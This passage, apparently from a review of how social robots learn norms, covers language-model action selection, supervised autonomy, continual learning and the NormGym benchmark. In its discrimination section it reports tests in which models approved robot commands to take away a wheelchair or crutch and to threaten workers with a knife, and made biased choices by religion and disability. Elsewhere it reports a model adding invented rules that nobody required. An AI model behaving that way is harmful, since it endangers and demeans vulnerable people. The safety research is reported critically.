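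Here $i$ is text describing the task and the situation, $l_\pi$ is the description of the action, and $s$ is the robot's state. The language model supplies the first factor, the probability that $l_\pi$ is a fitting continuation of $i$. The second factor is the probability that the robot can complete the action.

Suppose the text reads "The child has failed three times to find food for the snake. The robot should", and the language model gives "hand the child a sticker" a probability of 0.45, "encourage the child" 0.35, "wait" 0.15 and "congratulate the child" 0.05. The robot has no stickers, so the second factor for handing one over is 0. If the robot can do the other three without fail, it encourages the child.

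This method also works for actions that nobody has demonstrated, whereas the school robot could never propose them. But the language model's score measures how well words fit a text, and the model learned from texts by many groups with different customs. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what this child or this school expects.

Many robots now also speak sentences written by a language model. Engineers could check all 655 actions before the Plymouth robot entered a school, but they cannot check every sentence a model might produce. The supervisor also needs longer to check a sentence than an action. She can take in "congratulate" at a glance, but at four words a second she needs 5 seconds to read a 20-word reply. The correction window would therefore have to be longer than 5 seconds, which is an awkward silence in a conversation.

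### How well the models judge a situation

*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) tested a robot that consulted a vision-language model about how far away people were and where they were looking. The model described what a person was doing, inferred what the person wanted and chose the robot's response. A Wizard of Oz operator, who had also helped label the study's data, then checked each output against the clip.

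The model handled 14 of the 17 cases about distance correctly (82%), though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere between about 57% and 96%. Gaze was harder, and the researchers tried two ways of prompting the model, either comparing several of its answers or having it criticise its own draft. Each produced a correct description in 65 of 108 cases (60%), but not the same 65. The robot's actions were better than its descriptions, which is possible because the same response can be appropriate under several interpretations of a scene.

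When the model was very uncertain, the robot made a tentative "probe" instead of a full approach. The operator judged 5 of 11 probes appropriate with one way of prompting and 10 of 22 with the other. Some of these cases had no single right answer, since a person who stares at a robot may be welcoming it or merely curious. Still, since fewer than half of the probes were judged appropriate, the robot could benefit from asking a person when it is unsure.

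In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked three small vision-language models to rate robot actions in pictures of rooms, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The models' typical error was about 0.85 points, but the correlation between their ratings and people's was only 0.22 for the best model and −0.16 for the worst, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A model can have a small error without being able to tell better actions from worse ones. For example, if people rate one action 2 and another 4, a model that always answers 3 is off by only one point on each.

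These models had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the result is a poor guide to the leading commercial systems. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) uses video to test newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. One of its prompts gives a model the wording of the possible actions without the scene. This is a useful check because a model can recognise "shout at the guest" as wrong without understanding anything about the guest.

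A general verdict on these models is hard to give. *InterSocialBench* (2026), which compares people's and language models' preferences for how companion robots behave, cites a finding by Wachowiak and colleagues that agreement between language models and people depends on the task.

### Discrimination and harmful instructions

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested whether a language model would have a robot treat people differently because of who they are. They wrote prompts for SayCan-style choices, such as whether to stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away, and changed only the description of the person. For simplicity, they assumed the robot could carry out every option equally well. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B.

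Some choices were offensive. Asked which facial expression a robot should show, Mistral chose disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people. GPT-3.5 chose sadness for people who were blind or paralysed, and assigned them little trust as workmates. For every disability but one, it preferred to ask a non-disabled person to cook dinner. It also predicted that autistic people, and no other group, would want the robot to stand far away. Some may want that, but a therapy robot that kept its distance from every autistic child would be of little use.

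The bias did not always run against disadvantaged groups. For example, both models tended to give white and able-bodied people a low priority for rescue. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. A question about who has a dirty office got different answers for "Romani" and for an older name for the same people, which many of them consider a slur.

For the safety tests, the researchers wrote 31 harmful tasks alongside ordinary ones such as making coffee. A model failed if it rated any harmful task as acceptable or feasible, or any impossible task as feasible. Every model failed, according to a Carnegie Mellon University announcement (Lindahl, 2025). The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. Several rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife.

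These results call for caution. The researchers first posted the study in June 2024, and companies have since replaced both models in the discrimination tests. "Feasible" is also ambiguous. A model that calls it feasible for a robot arm to take away a crutch may be right that the arm can do it, and in one version of the test the researchers asked only how difficult each task was, not whether it was permissible. The rule that one failure is enough is deliberately strict. Azeem and colleagues defend it by comparison with aircraft, which nobody would fly with passengers after a critical part had failed in a small test.

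Azeem and colleagues point out that a robot may learn a person's religion or disability from conversation or through its camera, even if its designer doesn't supply that information. Such details are especially hard to keep from a vision-language model because they can be visible in the images it receives, as when a child is in a wheelchair.

Supervised autonomy protects people from some of these failures better than from others. A fixed list of harmless actions prevents violence whatever the language model outputs, and a supervisor with a veto would stop an insult. But she can miss discrimination, because it may show only in the overall pattern. Suppose a robot praises most children after 60% of their correct answers, but children in wheelchairs after only 45%. When the robot stays silent, this looks normal, and the supervisor has no proposal to veto. To have a good chance of detecting the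 difference, someone would need to compare about 170 correct answers from each group, which requires the logs of many sessions and can't be done by watching one child.

### Three ways to learn from people's judgements

Robots that use pre-trained models still need correction, and three studies from 2026 obtained it from people in different ways. *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) used the public's ratings and reactions to adjust how a robot talked in a Japanese shopping mall. Karpinski and colleagues (2026) trained a network to judge a robot's actions in one kind of room after another. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied what a robot can learn from the timing of a person's interruptions.

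| Study | What people did | When they did it | Use on a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Visitors rated the robot or reacted to it; researchers judged the reactions | After each conversation | Yes, with the public |
| Karpinski and colleagues | Raters scored synthetic pictures | Before training | No |
| Wang and Fitzgerald | Supervisors watched a robot arm and corrected it | Live | No, only analysis afterwards |

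The mall study is therefore the only one of the three in which a deployed robot acted on what it had learned. None of them tested a veto before each action, which SPARC gives the supervisor.

### A talking robot in a shopping mall

The mall's robot, Sota, is 28 cm tall and looks like a child. It stood beside the floor map, greeted passers-by and gave directions. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family generated its replies. Song and colleagues gave it six ways of talking by combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. They set the level of detail with a single written instruction to the language model.

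Over 12 days and more than 1,400 conversations, the robot learned which way of talking worked best under three definitions of success:

- *Rating*: the visitor gave the conversation at least 6 out of 7 on a tablet.
- *Closure*: the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye.
- *Turns*: the robot and the visitor each spoke at least twice.

For closure and turns, three of the researchers watched the robot's camera live and, after each conversation, voted on whether it had succeeded. As with TAMER and other earlier methods based on human rewards, the vote came too late to change what the visitor had heard. The robot could still experiment on the public with little risk, because the researchers had tried all six ways of talking and agreed that they were natural and safe.

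The robot used *Thompson sampling*, a method for choosing between options while still learning about them. For each way of talking $a$, the program keeps a count of successes, $\alpha_a$, and a count of failures, $\beta_a$, each starting from a small value.

1. Before a conversation, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each way of talking from the probability distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha_a, \beta_a)$. The draws average $\alpha_a/(\alpha_a+\beta_a)$ and vary more when there is little evidence.
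2. The robot talks in the way that received the highest number.
3. After a success, the program adds 1 to $\alpha_a$. After a failure, it adds 1 to $\beta_a$.

The robot thus chooses promising options often and doubtful ones occasionally, though the chance of choosing a doubtful one can be small. It first tried each way of talking about five times under each definition. For closure, normal and concise speech succeeded in four of its first five conversations, while slow and detailed speech failed in all five. If both numbers start at 1, slow and detailed speech then has less than a 1% chance of getting the higher draw.

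The table gives the share of successful conversations and, in brackets, how many conversations the robot held in each way.

| Way of talking | Rating | Closure | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41% (44) | 33% (96) | 60% (198) |
| Slow, detailed | 49% (39) | 0% (9) | 25% (8) |
| Normal, concise | 63% (98) | 39% (148) | 56% (99) |
| Normal, detailed | 61% (240) | 36% (105) | 50% (18) |
| Fast, concise | 38% (16) | 39% (114) | 44% (27) |
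| Fast, detailed | 56% (43) | 0% (8) | 60% (117) |

Song and colleagues conclude that no way of talking is best in general and that what the robot learns depends on how success is defined. Visitors rated speech at normal speed highest, but slow, concise speech and fast, detailed speech kept conversations going best. The researchers suggest that a slow pace may encourage visitors to ask clarifying questions. But a visitor also has to ask again if a short answer left out which floor the shop is on, and the robot would then be rewarded for giving an incomplete answer.

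It is much less clear that learning made the robot better. The researchers also ran the robot with a way of talking chosen at random for each conversation. Totals calculated from their appendix show that the learning robot succeeded in 57% of conversations by rating, 36% by closure and 57% by turns, compared with 58%, 37% and 58% with random choices. Song and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because they collected most of the random data on holidays and most of the rest on weekdays, when the visitors were different. Learning may have helped on weekdays, but the study contains no evidence that it did.

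The holiday data also cast doubt on some of what the robot learned. Fast, concise speech received high ratings in 74% of 76 random conversations, compared with 38% of 16 when the robot was learning from ratings. Fast, detailed speech led to a goodbye in 47% of 74 random conversations, but in none of the learning robot's eight attempts. The researchers attribute those failures to long answers dragging out the conversation. At the 47% rate, eight failures in a row would occur about once in 170 times, so the difference is probably not due to chance. If holiday visitors do prefer a different way of talking, a robot that learns from Monday to Friday will serve them badly at the weekend because of distribution shift, even though the robot, its task and the building have not changed.

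Song and colleagues also looked at whether the situation mattered. People on their own seemed to prefer normal, detailed answers, and some ways of talking did worse in a crowd. These findings are tentative, because the researchers estimated 114 effects and only 10 passed the usual test of significance. Up to about six might have passed by chance.

### Learning about new rooms without forgetting old ones

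A neural network that learns something new tends to lose what it learned before, because the training changes the numbers that stored the old knowledge. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and methods that try to prevent it belong to *continual learning*. The school robot avoided this by keeping all its examples. However, it relied on values that engineers had chosen by hand, whereas a network can learn directly from pictures.

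Karpinski and colleagues note that starting a conversation may be welcome in a crowded living room but disruptive in a crowded meeting room. They used 2,000 synthetic pictures of a Pepper robot, half in a home and half in five office spaces such as a hallway and a meeting room. People had rated nine actions in each picture, including vacuuming, carrying drinks and starting a conversation. The researchers trained a network on the six settings one after another, then tested how well it predicted the ratings for new pictures of all six.

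To reduce forgetting, the program keeps some old pictures in memory and mixes them with the new ones during training. The memory holds 60 pictures, or 5% of the training set, so when the network reaches the last room, it has about a dozen from each earlier room.

The network also receives two versions of every picture. One shows the room with boxes covering the people, robots and pets, plus ten decoy boxes to hide where these figures stand. The other shows only the figures on a blank background. Separate parts of the network process the two versions, and another part combines the results into nine ratings. This separation is meant to let the network apply what it has learned about people to a new room with different furniture.

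In the table, the error is in points on the five-point scale. Forgetting is the average rise in error for earlier rooms after training on later ones.

| Training | Separated: error | Separated: forgetting | Whole picture: error | Whole picture: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room by room, no memory | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Room by room, with memory | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| All rooms at once | 0.76 | – | 0.75 | – |

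The memory reduced forgetting by more than half in both versions of the network, but there was little forgetting to prevent. Even without a memory, the error on earlier rooms rose by no more than a tenth of a point. Either the norms in the six rooms were fairly similar or the network had not learned much that was specific to each. Separating people from rooms changed the error by less than it typically varied between repeated runs, and the order of the rooms in training also had only a modest effect.

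Karpinski and colleagues report that their network outperformed every other system they tested. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.55, against 0.22 for the best small vision-language model. Their comparison with an earlier method for teaching robots appropriate actions means little, however. That method had an error of 2.09 after the researchers adapted it to the task. Answering "3" every time could never produce an error above 2, so the adapted version cannot have worked properly.

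All this evidence comes from pictures, with no robot acting and no supervisor watching. Speed might also be a problem in use. Finding the figures in a picture took about a quarter of a second at low resolution but 7.2 seconds at full resolution, and a child may have left the room by then.

The ratings also hide disagreement, because each picture had about three per action and the researchers averaged them. If two people rate a conversation 5 and the third rates it 1, the network learns to predict 3.7, a rating none of them gave. *InterSocialBench* instead keeps each respondent's judgements together under a pseudonym, so researchers can test whether a system predicts what a particular person would want.

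### What the moment of a correction reveals

When a supervisor interrupts a robot, she reveals both the action she wanted and that the robot's behaviour had been tolerable until just then. Wang and Fitzgerald tried to use both pieces of information. They analysed 876 corrections from an earlier experiment in which 120 people watched a robot arm pick up objects and put them down, and could stop and redirect it at any time.

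The aim was to learn a function $V$ that gives a higher value to behaviour a person likes better. Nobody had rated the behaviour, so Wang and Fitzgerald derived comparisons from the corrections. Let $x_t$ describe the robot's behaviour at time $t$, and let the person step in at time $t_c$. One assumption is that the behaviour got steadily worse before the interruption:

$$V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) \quad \text{for } t < t_c.$$

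The other is that the person's correction was better than what the robot had planned to do next. To compare the two paths, the researchers divided each into 30 corresponding points and assumed that

$$V(x_j^{\text{corrected}}) > V(x_j^{\text{planned}}) \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, 30.$$

A small neural network then learned values that satisfied as many of these comparisons as possible, with some allowance for inconsistency. The correction only has to be better than the robot's plan, not perfect.

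The researchers could not observe people's true values directly, so they tested the function on two related tasks, inferring where the person wanted the arm to go and predicting how soon the person would step in. In the tests used to select the models, predictions of timing were more accurate using the behaviour before an interruption than using the corrections themselves, with average errors of 0.94 and 1.18 seconds. The corrections were more useful for inferring the goal. Combining the two worked well on both tasks, even for people whose corrections the network had not seen.

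Forecasting corrections was easier here than it would be in practice, because the program had access to the correct goal and every movement in the data ended in a correction. It therefore had to predict only when a person would step in, not whether she would. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not use the learned values to control the arm, so it is unknown whether people would have had to correct it less.

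Some social mistakes build up gradually, as errors do when a robot arm drifts off course. A supervisor who accepts four encouragements in a row and vetoes the fifth may have found the robot more tiresome each time. SPARC counts the first four as successes. Under Wang and Fitzgerald's assumption, each would count as slightly worse than the one before, and the robot might learn to stop at three.

The assumption would have misled the robot in Plymouth, though. When the supervisor's only reason for refusing proposals was to slow things down, the program would have treated the refusals as evidence that the robot's earlier behaviour had been getting worse.

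### What is left for the supervisor to teach

Pre-trained models can handle some of what a SPARC robot had to leave to its supervisor. When Ben, the invented child in the food game, mutters that he wants to work it out himself, a robot with a microphone and a language model could understand him and act on what he said. Ana's frightened look would be harder to interpret, given that a vision-language model described people's behaviour correctly in only 60% of the gaze cases.

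General models also lack information about local customs, such as which of many reasonable practices a particular school follows. One teacher may want praise after every correct answer and another only at the end of the task, and ratings from the public in a shopping mall would not show which a given teacher prefers. With a language model, the supervisor can now write "praise only when the task is finished", much as the researchers in the mall changed the length of Sota's answers with a sentence or two. *InterSocialBench* describes GRACE, a system that takes a similar approach by combining a language model's predictions with people's explanations. Writing an instruction takes the supervisor much less effort than giving a hundred demonstrations, but she still has to check whether the robot follows it and how it interprets "finished".

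Individual needs are harder to write down, since a supervisor may notice only during a session that a child dislikes being praised in front of others. Average ratings cannot replace her judgement here, and a guess based on the child's diagnosis may be worse than no guess, as GPT-3.5's prediction about autistic people suggests. Exceptions often depend on facts that a camera cannot record. For example, a supervisor who knows that a child's grandfather died yesterday will veto a joke that would have been fine last week.

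A pre-trained robot should therefore need fewer corrections than the Plymouth robot, but none of these studies measured how many of its proposals a supervisor would accept. A direct test would be to repeat the school trial with a language model proposing actions from the same list of 655, at a pace the supervisor can handle, and to count how many proposals she refuses in the first and twenty-fifth sessions.

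## Copying a teacher and following a norm

A robot can copy all of its supervisor's choices without learning what she was responding to. Suppose a supervisor has a tutoring robot encourage children who have stopped playing. Every child she picks is stuck and has made no move for at least ten seconds. The robot might learn to speak after ten seconds without a move, or to speak when a child is stuck. Both rules fit all her choices, but they lead to different behaviour when a child stops to think, as some children in Plymouth did.

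Researchers disagree about how much the difference between copying a teacher and following a norm matters. Those who teach robots by example care mainly that the robot behaves reliably, and point out that experts can often show what they cannot put into words. Others argue that a robot among people needs *norm competence*, the ability to recognise which norms apply, act on them, weigh them when they conflict, and explain or repair a violation.

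### Telling two rules apart

Suppose the robot's inputs include the time since the child's last move and the number of failed moves in the last minute. It now has the information it needs, which it lacked when it could not tell Ana and Ben apart. But the two rules lead to the same action in all of its lessons, so the robot cannot tell from them which one to follow.

| Child | Seconds since last move | Failed moves in the last minute | "Speak after ten seconds" | "Speak when the child is stuck" |
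|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every child in the demonstrations | 10 or more | 3 or more | Encourage | Encourage |
| A child who waits on purpose | 12 | 0 | Encourage | Wait |
| A child who is stuck but keeps trying | 2 | 5 | Wait | Encourage |

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Let $T$ be the timer rule, $K$ the rule about being stuck, and $E$ a new piece of evidence. By Bayes' theorem,

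$$\frac{P(K \mid E)}{P(T \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid K)}{P(E \mid T)} \cdot \frac{P(K)}{P(T)}.$$

When a child is both inactive and stuck, the two rules predict encouragement equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. Even after a hundred such demonstrations, the robot has no more reason to prefer one rule than it had at the start.

A veto can distinguish them. Suppose the robot follows the timer rule and proposes to encourage a child who is waiting on purpose, and the supervisor refuses. If she refuses 90% of bad proposals and 10% of good ones, her refusal is nine times as likely under $K$ as under $T$. But the supervisor in Plymouth refused many proposals that she considered valid. If she had refused 40% of the good ones, the ratio would be only 2.25, and the robot would need three vetoes to learn as much as it would from one by the more careful supervisor.

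Vetoes also reveal only wrong proposals, not the times when the robot should have acted but proposed nothing. Under the timer rule, the robot proposes no encouragement for the third child in the table, so the supervisor has nothing to refuse. She has to notice the child's trouble and start the action herself. The school robot's tablet let supervisors start actions, but the 2015 experiment did not.

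The robot can learn faster if the supervisor gives a reason. If she says "leave him, he's thinking", she rules out the timer as the explanation and tells the robot what to look for. Her marks on the Plymouth tablet were a limited version of this, since they showed the program which parts of the state mattered. But the robot still has to learn which inputs indicate that a child is thinking. The number of failed moves is a poor guide, because a child who has no idea what to try may make no moves.

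In real lessons, far more than two rules fit the supervisor's behaviour. If five features were present every time she encouraged a child, 31 rules that each require one or more of those features would fit. A case without one of the features cuts this to 15 if she still encourages the child, or 16 if she does not. Choosing such cases deliberately is therefore more efficient than waiting for them. An adult could play a child who waits on purpose, then one who keeps trying and failing, and the supervisor would show what she wants in each case.

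### The case for teaching by example

Teaching by example has an advantage when nobody can write the rules down. The gym instructor, for example, could find no general rule for his jokes. Senft (2018), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human supervision*, points out that the engineer often knows little about what the user wants, whereas the user knows what to expect of the robot.

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (2020) provides some evidence that people recognise more norms than they can list. Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do there. On average, people listed 3.7 to 7.4 norms per place. About 77% mentioned the most common prescription for a place, but fewer than a quarter mentioned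 the tenth most common.

In a second study, 100 people only had to say whether a given norm applied. They accepted more than 90% of the leading prescriptions for each place, including ones that most people in the first study had not mentioned. Some of the gap between what people mentioned and what they accepted comes from the time limit and the effort of typing. People also accepted about half of the prescriptions that the researchers had taken from other places, so they may have been inclined to say yes. Even so, an engineer who asks an expert for her rules will probably get an incomplete list.

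People listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed on them less and took longer to recognise them. This favours a method that lets the supervisor react to the robot's proposals, because she can veto a tactless remark that she would not have thought to forbid in advance.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) point out in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that a robot learning from disapproval must first commit or witness a violation. A SPARC supervisor can also use the veto to prevent such a violation.

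Defenders of this approach can also argue that people don't hold each other to a higher standard. Children start inferring norms from what others do at the age of two or three, according to research that Malle, Bello and Scheutz cite. Few of these children could defend those norms in an argument. A child who gets encouragement from a robot when she needs it benefits just as much whether the robot follows an explicit norm or copies well-chosen examples.

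This is a strong argument for judging robots by their conduct, but it doesn't show that copying is enough, because a robot's conduct in new situations depends on which rule it has learned. A tutor that has learned the timer rule will be unreliable with children who take longer to think.

### The case for explicit norms

Malle and colleagues, unlike Bicchieri, count an instruction as a norm only if enough people in a community both follow it and demand that others do. Someone complies with the norm only if she acts as she does because she knows that people follow and demand it. A robot that encourages children because the situation matches a stored example does not comply with a norm in this sense, even if its behaviour is perfect.

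The 2020 paper writes a norm as a list of five parts:

$$N = \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle.$$

Comparing this list with what the school robot stored shows how much is missing.

| Part of a norm | What the school robot stored |
|---|---|
| $S$, the community | Nothing |
| $C$, the context | The values connected with what the supervisor had marked |
| $A$, the action | One of 655 actions |
| $D_f$, how strongly people forbid or demand the action, from −1 to 1 | A reward of −1 or 1 |
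| $P$, how widely people obey the norm | Nothing |

The rewards differ in meaning from $D_f$, though they resemble a crude version of it. A norm with a force of 1 requires an action, and a force of 0 leaves it optional. When the supervisor accepted a proposal, she may only have meant that it would do no harm. The robot stored a reward of 1 whether she thought the action was required or merely harmless, so it could not learn that some encouragement is optional.

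The strength of a norm matters most when it conflicts with another norm. Suppose a child is concentrating on feeding the mouse while the snake is about to starve. A norm against interrupting has a force of −0.4, and a norm to warn children about a starving animal has a force of 0.7. The robot should speak, because that breaks only the weaker norm. If the child has asked it to be quiet, the norm against interrupting might have a force of −0.9, and then the robot should wait. Kasenberg and Scheutz published an algorithm of this kind in 2018, in which the penalty for a violation increases with the norm's strength and the violation's duration.

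The school robot would instead copy the most similar stored example. It might do the right thing if its supervisor had faced the same conflict before. But it could not recognise the situation as a conflict, so it could not decide to ask her.

A robot with an explicit norm can also explain itself when a child asks, "Why did you interrupt me?" It can answer that the snake was about to starve and that it is supposed to warn her. The school robot could at best have pointed to the stored example it had matched, much as people justify a decision by precedent. A supervisor could use that answer to find and delete a bad example, but a child would learn only that the robot had once done the same thing to somebody else.

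Responding to blame is harder than answering a question. The robot has to work out which norm the person thinks it broke and whether it did, and then apologise or justify itself. If the complaint is fair, it should also change its behaviour. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz count a vocabulary for talking about norms as part of moral competence, along with the norms themselves, moral judgement and moral action.

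In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) make a similar argument against inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people and infers what reward they seem to be pursuing. They argue that explicit norms are necessary for basic social coordination and for moral reasoning between people and machines. This seems too strong for simple coordination, because people in the traffic and classroom examples in this debate coordinate with little or no discussion. The claim is more convincing for moral reasoning, which requires people to be able to say what they disagree about.

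Explicit norms also have weaknesses. Malle, Bello and Scheutz concede that people rarely give explicit instructions and that the instructions they give never fully describe the context or the action. A robot with the norm "if a child is stuck, encourage her" still has to recognise a stuck child, which is most of the problem. A robot with a language model could also give a plausible justification that had no influence on what it did. Its explanation is useful only if the norm it cites controls its actions.

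The two sides differ less in practice than in their arguments. Malle, Bello and Scheutz recommend a hybrid: designers give the robot a starting set of norms, and it learns others from instruction, observation and disapproval. The 2020 paper describes a "norm learning game" in which the system proposes a sequence of actions for a given situation and a user comments on them. This resembles SPARC, except that it starts with norms collected from a community and uses no robot. The developers would then move to virtual reality, and deploy the robot only after it had proved reliable.

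### Whose norm the robot learns

Even the rule "encourage a child who is stuck" may be only one person's habit. Malle and colleagues illustrate the difference between a habit and a norm with a beach on a hot day, where many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. An observer can tell because waiting inconveniences each person and benefits the others, people do it in much the same way, and they tell off somebody who pushes in.

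A robot that learns from one supervisor has no evidence of how many other tutors act as she does, or whether they would object if she acted differently. However many decisions she makes, they all come from one tutor, so they cannot establish what tutors in general consider appropriate.

Suppose the supervisor likes to wait ten seconds before encouraging a child, most teachers at the school would wait thirty, and Ben wants no encouragement at all. A robot that learns from the supervisor's demonstrations will acquire her habit. To learn the profession's standard, it would need examples from several teachers, or sources like those Malle and colleagues suggest for a nursing robot, such as training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. It could ask Ben what he wants.

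The child's wishes should not always take priority. A child may want the robot to give away every answer, which a good tutor would refuse to do. It would make sense for professional standards to set the limits, for the child's wishes to decide within them, and for the supervisor's taste to settle the rest. A SPARC robot could not apply this order of priority, because it receives the same veto whatever the supervisor's reason.

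People disagree about norms in much simpler situations. In *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026), 210 people read short scenes in which someone asks a robot for an object without saying which one. In one scene, a person who is cooking says "hand me the spatula", with clean and dirty spatulas nearby. The researchers had predicted which object people would choose if they followed a norm such as cooking with clean tools. That object got the most votes, or tied for the most, in 51 of the 120 scenes, and the researchers kept only those.

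Even in these scenes, agreement was modest. Between 31% and 65% of people chose only the predicted object, depending on the norm. The share was lowest for a conflict in a library, where the researchers expected people to clear dirty items off the floor before dealing with books and other objects. In those scenes, 29% did not choose the predicted object at all. Each scene had only nine or ten respondents. The request was also deliberately ambiguous, so some people may have agreed about the norm but not about what the speaker meant.

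Abrams and colleagues then generated 9,000 variations of the 51 scenes to test language models. They report that even the strongest models struggled to identify and apply the norms consistently, particularly when norms were implicit or in conflict. Some of these errors are debatable, because a model that agreed with a large minority of people would still count as wrong. But models also gave inconsistent answers to nearly identical scenes, which is a fault whichever community's norms the robot is supposed to follow.

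None of these studies compares cultures, although the problem would probably be greater between cultures. Abrams and colleagues mention an earlier household robot project in which a language model treated all drawers as equivalent, even though people in different cultures organise them differently. One argument for teaching by example is that a robot that learned from one family where the knives belong would at least learn a local custom, though it would need new lessons in another home.

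### NormGym: learning the customs of strangers

Most tests of social knowledge ask about customs that a language model could have read about. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether a model can learn customs it has never met. They invented 50 arbitrary norms, so that good manners from elsewhere would be of little use:

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
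| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Members of each group must sit in their own area |

The model controls a newcomer in a simulated community of 6 to 10 agents on a grid that represents a place such as a café. Simple programs control all the others. The test has two phases:

1. For 200 steps, the newcomer pursues its own goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It sees where everyone goes, and a red X marks any agent that breaks the hidden norm. After each step, the model writes down what it thinks the norm is.
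2. The model then keeps its final guess and does new tasks, three in the café where it learned and three in a place it has not seen. The researchers arranged these so that the shortest route always breaks the norm.

The second step adds the contrasting cases that ordinary demonstrations lack. A newcomer that has obeyed the norm only by coincidence will now break it. To succeed, it has to complete both of its goals without breaking the norm.

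| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 88% |

The models had little trouble with the tasks themselves. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always succeeded once the researchers told it the norm. Most failures therefore occurred because the models did not infer the norm.

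The human score overstates typical human performance because it is the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. The researchers wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, not to measure the average person. The comparison shows that people can learn the norms, but not how far the models fall short of a typical human.

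Li and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learner from scratch on each norm for a million steps. The better version succeeded in 12.7% of the café tests but only 2.0% of those elsewhere, so most of what it had learned applied only to the café. The language models' success rates fell much less outside the café, which suggests that their guesses about the norm still applied there.

To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely imitating the other agents, the researchers took eight norms on which it had been perfect and gave all those agents an irrelevant shared habit, such as pausing after every move. The model stayed perfect on six of the norms. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence for rules about queueing and giving way. Under these conditions, it could usually tell a habit from a norm, probably because a red X never appeared when an agent broke the habit.

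### What the models learned from

The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others break the norm, and hardly anything from seeing others obey it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It kept that conclusion after seeing other agents come closer 173 times without a penalty, and reconsidered only when it was penalized itself. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

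This is fairly encouraging for supervised autonomy. A veto tells the robot that its own next action would be wrong, which resembles the evidence these models used best. A robot that learned a classroom's customs by watching it for a week would rely on the kind they used worst. However, nobody has tested vetoes in NormGym, and a veto is one supervisor's judgement, which can be wrong, whereas the red X is always correct.

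The models' written guesses partly support both sides of the argument about explicit norms. Claude Opus 5 had the best scores, but 43% of the rules in its final guesses were spurious, and another 29% only repeated its instructions. For one norm about the shape of a queue, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and areas to avoid that nobody had required. So a machine can state its norms explicitly and still have many of them wrong. But anyone who reads the list can strike out the invented rules, which would be much harder to find in a network that had only learned to act.

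Training helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model that had failed all its tests, then tested it on norms it had not met before. It succeeded in 2.0% of tests when trained only to choose permissible actions, and in 13.7% when also trained to judge whether others were breaking the norm. With three tests for each of 17 norms, those rates amount to one success and seven successes. This is weak evidence that learning to judge others teaches a machine something that practising the right actions does not. Even after this training, the model revised its beliefs very little in response to what others did.

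NormGym tests only part of norm competence. The newcomer knows from its instructions that violations are penalized, so it may obey only to avoid the penalty. It faces one norm at a time, so norms never conflict. The norm also never changes, and nobody asks the newcomer to explain itself.

### Making way for each other

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies coordination between software and live people. In its computer game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross the same point first. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. A collision wipes out both scores and deducts a further 100 points from the driver and 150 from the pedestrian. The 96 participants played 3,456 games against each other, each lasting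 about six seconds.

By comparing good games with bad ones, the researchers arrived at three principles:

- *Outcome predictability*: both players can soon tell who will go first.
- *Value alignment*: one player claims priority and the other gives way, so that they do not both race or both hold back.
- *Advantage awareness*: the player in the better position usually goes first.

They measured the first with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A neural network estimates the probabilities of the three possible outcomes, which are that the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first, or they collide:

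$$h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

If all three are equally likely, the entropy $h$ is about 1.58. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, $h$ falls to about 0.57. The entropy fell early in good games, but before collisions it stayed high until late.

Yang and colleagues then wrote the principles into the instructions for a language model. Because the model was too slow to play live, they trained a small, fast program to imitate its decisions. When this program played with people, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with a program based on a model given only the rules of the game, and 43% higher than when people played each other. Its human partners also did better than with any other program. However, the three principles raised the combined score by only 12% over a simple instruction to avoid risks.

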